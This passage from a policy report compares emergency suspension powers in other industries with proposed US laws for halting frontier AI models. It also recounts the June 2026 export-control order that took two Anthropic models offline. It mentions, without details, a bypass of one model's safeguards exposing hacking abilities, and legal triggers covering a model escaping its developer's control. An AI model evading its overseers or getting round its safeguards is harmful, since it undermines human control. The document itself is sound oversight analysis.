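In *Memorandum and Order*, Corcoran refused to block the suspension. The doctors had argued that an imminent hazard meant a crisis, and that there could be no crisis if the government had long held much of the data. Corcoran instead asked whether serious harm was substantially likely before the normal process could finish.

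This test is much easier to apply than the dissolution test, because it specifies the period the official must consider. FDA staff estimated that the drug was causing between four and 60 deaths a month. Withdrawing it in the usual way would take another six to twelve months, during which between 10 and 700 people could die. Corcoran accepted that range, even though the top was 70 times the bottom. He had to decide only whether Califano had acted arbitrarily, not who was right about the drug.

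Califano also considered how likely the harm was, what would happen to patients who lost the drug, whether the FDA would probably withdraw it in the end, and whether a milder measure would work. The manufacturers suggested that new warning labels would be enough, but Califano thought labels would work too slowly, and Corcoran found this reasonable. The suspension allowed general sales to continue for 90 days, and the few patients who needed phenformin could still get it.

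Califano acted before the hearing finished, but his action was not otherwise early. By then, patients had died, Norway and Canada had taken phenformin off the market, and nine months had passed since an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended removing it.

Vaccines have a separate suspension rule, which the FDA used against Ixchiq, a chikungunya vaccine, in August 2025. The FDA (2025) cited 32 reports of serious reactions, including 21 hospitalizations and three deaths, as "reasonable grounds to believe" that the vaccine was a danger to health. Earlier that month, it had lifted a recommendation that people aged 60 and over stop taking the vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *FDA suspends license for chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq over serious safety concerns*. The suspension came one day after the manufacturer, Valneva, did not indicate that it would stop distribution voluntarily, according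 to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025).

That sequence suggests that formal orders are rare because a company that expects one has good reason to withdraw its product first. Psychiatric Times' *Government Report Faults FDA Drug Safety* reports GAO's finding that the FDA seldom uses its power to withdraw approval. RAPS's *How Often Does FDA Withdraw Drugs* describes an analysis of 215 notices about discontinued drugs, of which only 11 gave safety or effectiveness as the reason. Those figures do not show how many companies left the market because the FDA was about to force them out.

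### Banks that run short of capital, and banks that commit crimes

Banking has both the most mechanical trigger and one of the least used.

Congress added section 38 to the Federal Deposit Insurance Act in 1991, after hundreds of savings institutions had failed while regulators gave them more time. Under this mechanical rule, restrictions on a bank tighten as its capital falls. Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold everything and paid its debts. An undercapitalized bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. Once tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2% of total assets, regulators generally have 90 days to put the bank into receivership or conservatorship, or to document why another action would be better.

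US regulators step in when a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its total assets. The bank can still pay its depositors at that point, but waiting until it cannot would cost the deposit insurance fund more. Regulators do not need to show that the bank has broken a law or that its managers behaved badly.

The capital trigger doesn't always work. Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, with about $307 billion in assets, still counted as well capitalized when regulators seized it in September 2008. They closed it because customers had withdrawn $16.7 billion in ten days and it was running out of cash. Regulators could also close a bank on the broader ground that it was in an unsafe condition. A fixed threshold can force reluctant officials to act, but they also need some discretion in case the threshold measures the wrong thing.

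Under a 1992 law, when a national bank is convicted of money laundering, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, must give notice that it intends to terminate the bank's charter and must hold a hearing. When the conviction is for certain crimes under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to watch for laundering, the Comptroller can choose whether to start this process.

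Even after a conviction, the Comptroller must consider whether senior managers were involved, whether the bank cooperated and improved its controls, and whether the local community would lose banking services before deciding whether to terminate the bank's charter. Much the same considerations led a New York judge to refuse to dissolve the National Rifle Association.

No large bank seems to have lost its charter this way. In 2012 HSBC admitted serious failures in its money-laundering controls and paid about $1.9 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement, which avoided a conviction and therefore a charter hearing. TD Bank's US subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2024 to a conspiracy that included money laundering. It kept its charter, but regulators capped the size of its US retail banking business. Charter revocation, the penalty Congress wrote for the worst cases, has apparently been too severe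 to use on a big bank, but regulators were willing to impose a cap.

### What makes it easier to act early

The most useful feature of these regimes is that the company has to show that its product is safe, whereas a state trying to dissolve a company has to prove grave misconduct. In 1979 the FAA could ground the DC-10 merely because it doubted that the aircraft met the standards, and the aircraft stayed grounded until those doubts were resolved. Regulators can lose this advantage in practice. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy was supposed to justify a delay, but NRC officials ended up worrying about whether they had enough proof to insist on the original date.

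Clear rules also help regulators act quickly. The NRC could act within a week at Peach Bottom because it is easy to tell whether an operator is asleep, while the cracks at Davis-Besse led to months of argument about probabilities. A rule can cover early warning signs rather than the disaster itself, as rules on training records and capital ratios do, because problems show up in these before an aircraft crashes or a bank fails.

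Officials can also justify a temporary order on weaker evidence than a permanent one. On a simple expected-cost view, stopping an activity is worthwhile if the probability of the harm it would prevent is greater than the cost of stopping divided by the cost of the harm. If the harm would cost $10 billion and closing the company would cost $5 billion, the probability must exceed 50%. If a pause would cost $250 million, the probability only needs to exceed 2.5%. These numbers are illustrative, and a pause may merely delay the harm, but they show why a judge could reasonably refuse to dissolve a company on evidence that would easily justify suspending its product for a month.

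A narrow target lowers *C* in the same way. Boeing's workers kept building other aircraft while the MAX was grounded, and Ciba-Geigy, one of the makers of phenformin, had many other drugs to sell. Narrow orders are also easier to reverse, since the company still exists if the regulator changes its mind.

These features made early action possible but did not guarantee it. The FAA had most of them in 2018 and still did not ground the 737 MAX until after a second crash.

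### Whether large companies lose their licences

Outside banking, the regulators in these examples paused a product or a plant at large companies, and revoked the whole authority to operate only from small ones. McDonnell Douglas, Boeing and Philadelphia Electric continued the rest of their business.

Favoritism is one possible explanation, but there are more innocent ones. According to GAO, air taxis had 15 times the accident rate of major airlines in 1990, so one would expect the FAA to revoke more of their certificates. A large company also tends to have many products, so a regulator can stop one of them instead of shutting down the whole company. The regulator does not have that option with an air taxi company that has two aircraft and one dishonest manager.

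Banking is the exception, as Washington Mutual shows. Regulators closed the bank and sold its banking business to JPMorgan Chase the same day. Its branches opened as usual the next morning, so customers hardly noticed, though the owners lost nearly everything. Regulators were probably willing to end such a large bank partly because they could keep its services running. The same method would be of little use against a dangerous AI model, because the regulator would want to stop the service itself.

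A frontier developer would be somewhere between Boeing and a small airline. It may have several models, but much of its revenue could depend on the newest one, so a long suspension of that model might threaten the company even if its charter and other products were untouched.

### How far the comparison goes

Regulators in all four industries had measures of danger that most experts accepted. The FAA could compare a damaged pylon with a written design standard, and Califano could multiply phenformin's death rate by the number of months a hearing would take. Those measures came from decades of crashes, bank failures and patient records. No comparable record exists for catastrophic harm from AI, and experts disagree about how to measure a model's danger and how great it is. An official could still suspend a model for breaking a clear rule, such as a duty to report incidents or secure the weights,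 much as the NRC shut Peach Bottom over sleeping operators. It would be harder to copy the phenformin decision, which needed an estimate of how many people would die during the hearing.

Enforcement would be harder too. Anyone can see whether a 737 is flying, and an airline cannot quickly copy one. A developer can copy a model's weights in a few hours, and might keep using the model internally after withdrawing it from the public, which an inspector could easily miss.

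## What AI laws and bills would require before a model or developer is stopped

Congress had already given the FAA the power it used to ground the DC-10, but no US statute yet gives an official a similar power over frontier AI models. Several bills would create one. The most detailed would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model before it had hurt anyone, without showing that the developer had broken any rule. On paper, that is a much lower threshold than for dissolving a company. Much of the debate in Congress and among AI safety advocates has been about whether a court should have to approve the order first.

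### State laws rely on disclosure and fines

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety practices and to report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general enforces it by suing for civil penalties, according to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025). A developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, but the act doesn't let the state order a model offline.

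New York's RAISE Act comes closer because it requires a disclosure statement, but a developer only has to file the form, however dangerous its model is. Illinois's SB 315 does not seem to go further. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of one of the federal bills, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws.

None of the three appears to let a state stop a model because it is dangerous. New York's attorney general might instead try Executive Law 63(12), the statute used in the dozen business closures that Condon counted. It covers repeated illegality, and a developer that kept ignoring the RAISE Act would arguably meet that test. But the state could not start a case until the developer had broken the law several times, and the Northern Leasing case took four years to reach an order.

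### Earlier attempts to control releases

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for licensing AI developers. An independent body would have licensed companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models, on condition that they tested models before release, managed risks and reported incidents. A company without those programs could not have held a licence, even if nobody had proved that a particular model was dangerous. The framework left the details for later legislation, including when the body could take a licence away. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models around that time.

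California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have prohibited developers from releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them, according to *SB53 APCP Analysis July 2025* (2025), a legislative committee's analysis of the later SB 53. As first written, SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek penalties from a developer for poor safety practices even if nothing had gone wrong.

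Anthropic asked legislators that July to limit enforcement before harm occurred. In August, legislators amended the bill so that the attorney general could seek the largest penalties only if a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A developer that skipped its safety tests without causing such harm or risk would have avoided the largest penalties, though the attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction.

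Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message he agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". But SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not ban the release of dangerous models.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program of standardized and classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A developer could not deploy an advanced system without taking part in the program, and would owe at least $1 million a day if it did.

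The ban would depend on whether a developer cooperates with the tests, so a developer whose model did badly would apparently still be free to release it. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the department would use the results to recommend stricter rules to Congress, in the form of standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. Congress has not passed the bill.

### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

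The FRONTIER Act is the most developed proposal for stopping a model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026. It is numbered H.R. 9925 and had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's frontier-model provisions come from a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Moving them from the draft into the bill took only seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong.

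Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

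- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now or soon, but the disaster itself could come later. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon next year arguably presents a catastrophic risk today. A cautious Secretary might not read it that way. Another part of section 8 excuses the Secretary from giving advance notice when the risk is too imminent to allow it, which suggests the drafters were also thinking about how soon people would get hurt.

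The FRONTIER Act sets no minimum probability for a risk to be "material". A 1% chance of a mass-casualty attack might well qualify, but the Secretary would have to decide that before a judge considered the question. Finch also set no minimum probability in 1890 when he asked whether a company's conduct would "menace" the public.

More importantly, the Secretary doesn't have to show that the developer violated a statute, abused its powers or ignored a warning. The first three elements of the dissolution test all concern past misconduct by the company, and none appears in section 8. A careful developer whose model is unexpectedly dangerous could therefore receive an order as easily as a reckless one.

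Some dangerous models would still fall outside the definition. A model that helped thousands of criminals steal modest amounts might cause well over $1 billion in losses without any single incident reaching the threshold. The Act also does not count falls in share prices, or information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

### How an emergency order would work

Every suspension under section 8 starts with a provisional order. The Secretary can issue one on a preliminary determination, before the government has prepared a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the Secretary decides there is no time for this, the order must come with a written explanation, and the developer gets its chance afterwards.

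The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. The decision can therefore come as late as day 40, which leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. If the Secretary misses that deadline, a second provisional order must rest on materially different facts.

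At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Act does not define this phrase, but federal contracting rules use it as the standard for suspending a contractor, where it means roughly enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts adopted that meaning, the government could win with evidence too weak to win an ordinary civil trial. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so the developer would be asking the department that suspended its model to reverse its own decision.

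A final order requires a written finding stating the facts and the main reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing the risk, the Secretary must apply them and attach the results. The order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that point. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it or the risk has passed.

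#### Review by a court

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court has to set a schedule within 10 days, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. That standard is much like the one Corcoran applied when he refused to block the phenformin suspension.

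No court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. It appears, then, that a Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it before a judge. That is a long time for a developer whose competitors are releasing new models every few months.

The Act contains some protection against this kind of abuse. The Secretary must send every order, with the reasons for it, to four congressional committees within three days. But the committees can't lift an order, and the Secretary only has to publish final orders.

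#### Buyers, copies and internal use

The drafters seem to have considered evasion carefully. An order can cover a model's development and internal use as well as its release, so a developer could not withdraw a model from customers and keep running it in private. The order also binds affiliates, successors and anyone to whom the developer transfers its rights, so it would bind the buyer of a dissolved company's model weights. It extends to versions that are fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs.

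These provisions deal with the main weakness of dissolution, which is that a buyer can take over the model. They would help much less if the developer had already published the model's weights, because the order binds outsiders only if they know about it and act in concert with the developer.

An order can also be narrow. For example, the Secretary could let a developer keep offering a model to vetted companies, or resume offering it once particular safeguards are in place.

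Violating an order carries a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who does so willfully faces up to ten years in prison. A developer with tens of billions in revenue could afford the fines for a while, and the prison term would probably worry its executives more.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could presumably still rely on other grounds, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models in June. How much the clause would restrain officials depends on how willing judges are to question their stated reasons.

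### A kill switch and a duty of care

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day that Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, Roll Call reported (*AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

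Requiring developers to build a way to shut down their models may prove more useful than the power to order a shutdown. A suspension order depends on the developer being able to find and turn off every running copy of a model, and a developer that has never practised this might discover during an emergency that it can't.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Reuters, cited in Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Courts usually enforce one after somebody has been hurt, so the power to block models would have been the part of the bill that let the government act before a model caused harm.

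### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, describes an unfinished 37-page draft, last edited on September 29, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank. Rijo treated the draft's authorship as unverified because Anthropic's name does not appear in it. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has since acknowledged that the company shared it with a few congressional offices.

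The draft's trigger resembles the FRONTIER Act's. The government could block a model over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft is broader in that it covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

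The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to suspend a model, because it could not issue an order itself. The court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model.

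#### Whether a court would act too late

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case to the court, separate from anything an evaluator had said, and the model would presumably stay in use in the meantime.

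Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should take the model down first and argue about it later. His main reason is that some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, including a permanent loss of control. A wrongful suspension costs the developer money, but the government can lift it.

Mowshowitz also points out that an evaluator the developer chose may be the government's only source of information from inside the company. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. But the draft sets no standards or licensing for them, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering cheap, undemanding audits. If he is right, Commerce could easily go to court with very little evidence. NRC officials had a similar problem at Davis-Besse.

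The draft requires the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model running. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects to this omission. Suppose a 45-day suspension would cost $500 million and the feared attack would cost $50 billion. The suspension is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the attack, but a judge who considered only the cost of the suspension could not reach that conclusion. Most judges would probably consider both harms, because Commerce could hardly make its case without describing the attack, but it would still be better for the bill to require this.

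#### Anthropic's reply

Cimino replied to the critics in a public statement, which Mowshowitz quotes. He wrote that a court should be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as it can act quickly on urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He also wrote that courts should "apply a meaningful standard" because the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse. He accepted that too strict a standard could leave the power unused in a real emergency, and said Anthropic would keep discussing this.

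The comparison with workplace safety is fair up to a point. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the Labor Secretary asks a federal court to stop work that could kill or seriously injure someone before the normal enforcement process can remove the danger. The court can issue a temporary order lasting up to five days without notifying the employer, so requiring a judge's approval doesn't have to be slow. But an inspector can photograph an unsupported trench, and a judge needs no special training to see the problem. Evidence that a model could help make a bioweapon would take much longer to explain. Mowshowitz adds that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers that a court can weigh against the benefits, unlike the loss of control he worries about.

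Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse, because the government had forced two of its models offline four months earlier. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company targeted by a "capricious executive branch" and now focused on protecting itself. The concern could be valid even if self-protection was the motive. An administration that disliked a developer could seriously damage it with repeated suspensions, or get what it wanted just by threatening one. Mowshowitz, who is very critical of the draft, also takes the risk of such threats seriously.

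Anthropic's position on other federal powers is harder to follow. The draft bars every other agency from suspending a model, but Cimino wrote that it does not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. Both could be true if the bar applied only to suspensions over catastrophic risk. In that case, the draft would have given Anthropic little protection from another order like the one in June.

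Cimino said that the thresholds for the size of the harm came from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He also promised to rewrite the section on state laws. According to Hashim, the leaked version would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. On a broad reading, it might also have blocked a petition to dissolve a developer whose models threatened the public. Cimino said the revision would make clearer that states keep a role in areas such as regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model. In California, Newsom has set a November 16 deadline for a study of a frontier AI kill switch.

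The critics seem to be right that if a catastrophe is imminent, the government should not have to win a contested hearing while the model keeps running. Their case for leaving judges out for 45 days, as the FRONTIER Act does, is much weaker. A possible compromise would let the Secretary suspend a model immediately for about a week, after which the order would lapse unless a court extended it. The court could decide at that point whether the government's fear was reasonable, and leave the harder question of whether the model is actually dangerous for a longer suspension.

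The rule against deference is the hardest part of the draft to defend. A judge with no technical staff would have to decide afresh, probably within days, whether a model could cause a mass-casualty event. The judge could not give special weight to the views of evaluators who had spent months testing the model.

### The bills that followed in November and December

The next round of bills would require more of developers, and all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Trahan also published a revised FRONTIER Act.

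MONITOR has the strictest permission requirement, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The official would not have to show that a catastrophe was close, and could withhold approval until the developer had made its case. The FDA treats new drugs this way, and the approach shifts the burden of proof further onto the developer than any emergency power would. But a slow or timid regulator could hold back a safe and useful model for months without having to justify an order.

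The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider the act the strongest of the three and note that it is the first bill to address the speed of AI development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or how many resources go into building them. It could also require meaningful human oversight of development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

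The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The Secretary would get this power almost at once, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, developers would be subject to the emergency power without the testing that might help officials decide when to use it.

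Trahan's revision keeps independent evaluators instead of government ones and sets no binding federal safety standards. It also drops the July version's limits on state laws. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June discussion draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the override could reach all three state frontier laws. By December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws.

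None of these bills is close to passing. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its only Republican sponsor is Maloy. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the new Congress.

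### How the triggers compare

The table leaves out SB 53 and SB 315, because neither appears to let a state stop a model.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Who must show what | Duration and review | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | No current disclosure statement | Nobody; the ban is automatic | Developer files the statement | Until it files | Its frontier models in New York |
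| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | Unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm | A court, if the attorney general sues | Attorney general proves a violation | As the court orders; ordinary appeal | Release or use of the model |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (introduced in 2025) | Developer does not join federal testing | Nobody; the ban is automatic | Developer takes part in the tests | Until it takes part | Deployment |
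| FRONTIER Act, provisional order (July 2026 text) | Preliminary view that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Secretary shows "adequate evidence" at any hearing | Up to 45 days; almost no court review before a final order | Development, release or internal use of the model |
| FRONTIER Act, final order (July 2026 text) | Written finding of an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Secretary sets out facts and reasons | 90 days, renewable; deferential court review | Development, release or internal use of the model |
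| AI Kill Switch Act (introduced in July 2026) | Certain emergencies | Department of Homeland Security | Developer keeps a working means of shutdown | — | The model |
| Senate draft (reported in September 2026) | Unsafe model | Federal government | Developer owes a duty of care | — | The model |
| Anthropic's draft (leaked in October 2026) | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | Federal court | Commerce proves its case without deference | 45 days at first; the court rules before the model stops | Release or use of the model |
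| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, December 2026) | Unacceptable danger before release, or serious and immediate danger | Commerce Secretary | Model must meet federal standards | — | The model; possibly the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act (introduced in December 2026) | No approval for the model | New Commerce regulator | Developer obtains approval | Until approval | Release of the model |

Some proposals impose automatic bans or require approval, so they stop a model because the developer has not done something, which is easy to establish. The rest give officials emergency powers that depend on a prediction. Officials in other industries acted quickly on simple facts, such as a reactor operator being asleep, but hesitated over predictions, so officials would probably use the emergency powers less than their wording allows.

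### Whether any bill would bar a developer altogether

No proposal in the table clearly lets an official bar a company from developing AI. An order under the FRONTIER Act must identify the models it covers. The Secretary could name every frontier model a developer has, and the rule on derived models would cover many of their successors. But a new model trained from scratch would need its own order, and every order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings.

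A regulator could come closer to closing a developer under the two newest bills. If the agency enforcing MONITOR stopped trusting a developer, it could refuse every model the developer submitted. Under the SAFE AI Act, a strict enough limit on resources could prevent a company from training anything new. Either would be an indirect way to close a company, and a court would probably ask why the agency had not dealt with the models one at a time.

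The state that chartered the company would still decide whether to dissolve it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act limited state AI laws but expressly preserved generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers. Corporate dissolution statutes fit that description, so Delaware's attorney general could still seek dissolution in the Court of Chancery while a federal order kept the model offline.

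## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

None of those bills was law on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to stop offering its two newest models. The department used export controls, the rules on what US companies may send abroad. This is the closest a US developer has come to losing permission to deploy a frontier model. The models had been out for three days, and officials do not seem to have publicly identified any serious harm done with them.

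### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending against cyberattacks.

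The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but chief executive Dario Amodei resisted. If the report is right, the order resembles the FDA's suspension of the Ixchiq vaccine, which also followed a manufacturer's failure to withdraw its product.

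At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to it, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown. The rule covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

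Two weeks of talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5, the model ordinary customers had been using, stayed offline. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

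### Why a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

The order applied to people who are neither US citizens nor lawful residents, and to organizations incorporated outside the US. It did not bar Americans from using Fable 5, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

Checking users at login would not have been enough either, because many companies build models into their own software. A request may come from a sales tool or an automated agent that a foreign employee of an American customer is using. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers that they might have to trace all these indirect routes themselves.

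With a few months' notice, Anthropic might have built a system that preserved Americans' access to the models. The lack of notice turned a restriction on foreigners into a worldwide shutdown. Officials who want a narrow order therefore need to find out beforehand whether the developer can carry it out. If it can't, a judge comparing the order with less intrusive remedies should consider the order's practical effects as well as its wording.

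### A power borrowed from export law

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company, privately, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited two powers:

- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in countries such as China and Russia.
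- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Before the order took effect, Lutnick had to conclude that the risk was unacceptable, but he did not have to hold a hearing, publish evidence or warn Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement.

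The Export Control Reform Act also exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that companies normally use to challenge an agency. A court could probably have asked only whether Commerce had exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution.

#### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce might well have lost a challenge to its authority. Exporting technology usually means sending it abroad, but the regulations also count a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who asks Fable 5 a question receives neither. The user gets an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or code.

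The department's past statements support that argument. It said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not count as a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or code, is not an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think the department lacks this authority now.

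Commerce's best reply would be to point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese developers do this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, giving someone access looks more like handing over the technology. This reply's weakness is that the regulations do not treat releasing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, to a foreign person in the United States as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

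Even if access to a model is an export, the order's worldwide scope was hard to justify under a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, because it covered users in Britain as fully as users in China.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on June 23 to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, with no reported ruling, which probably left the court with little to decide. The foreign airlines that challenged the DC-10 ban had the same timing problem, though they eventually got a judgment.

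Anthropic complied and negotiated. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had filed confidentially that month to sell shares to the public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. A company in that position has good reason to prefer a deal in weeks to a judgment in months, even if its lawyers expect to win. Early emergency orders may therefore produce very little case law, even when their legal basis is doubtful.

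### How dangerous the models were

The government has not published its technical case. According to public accounts, a US company told senior officials that researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach the underlying model's hacking abilities, which include finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China would get access this way, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that this claim rests on anonymous sources.

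At the July hearing, Kessler would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. He told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department, does such assessments.

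Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5, the underlying model, finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. The dispute was over how much of that ability the Amazon method had exposed.

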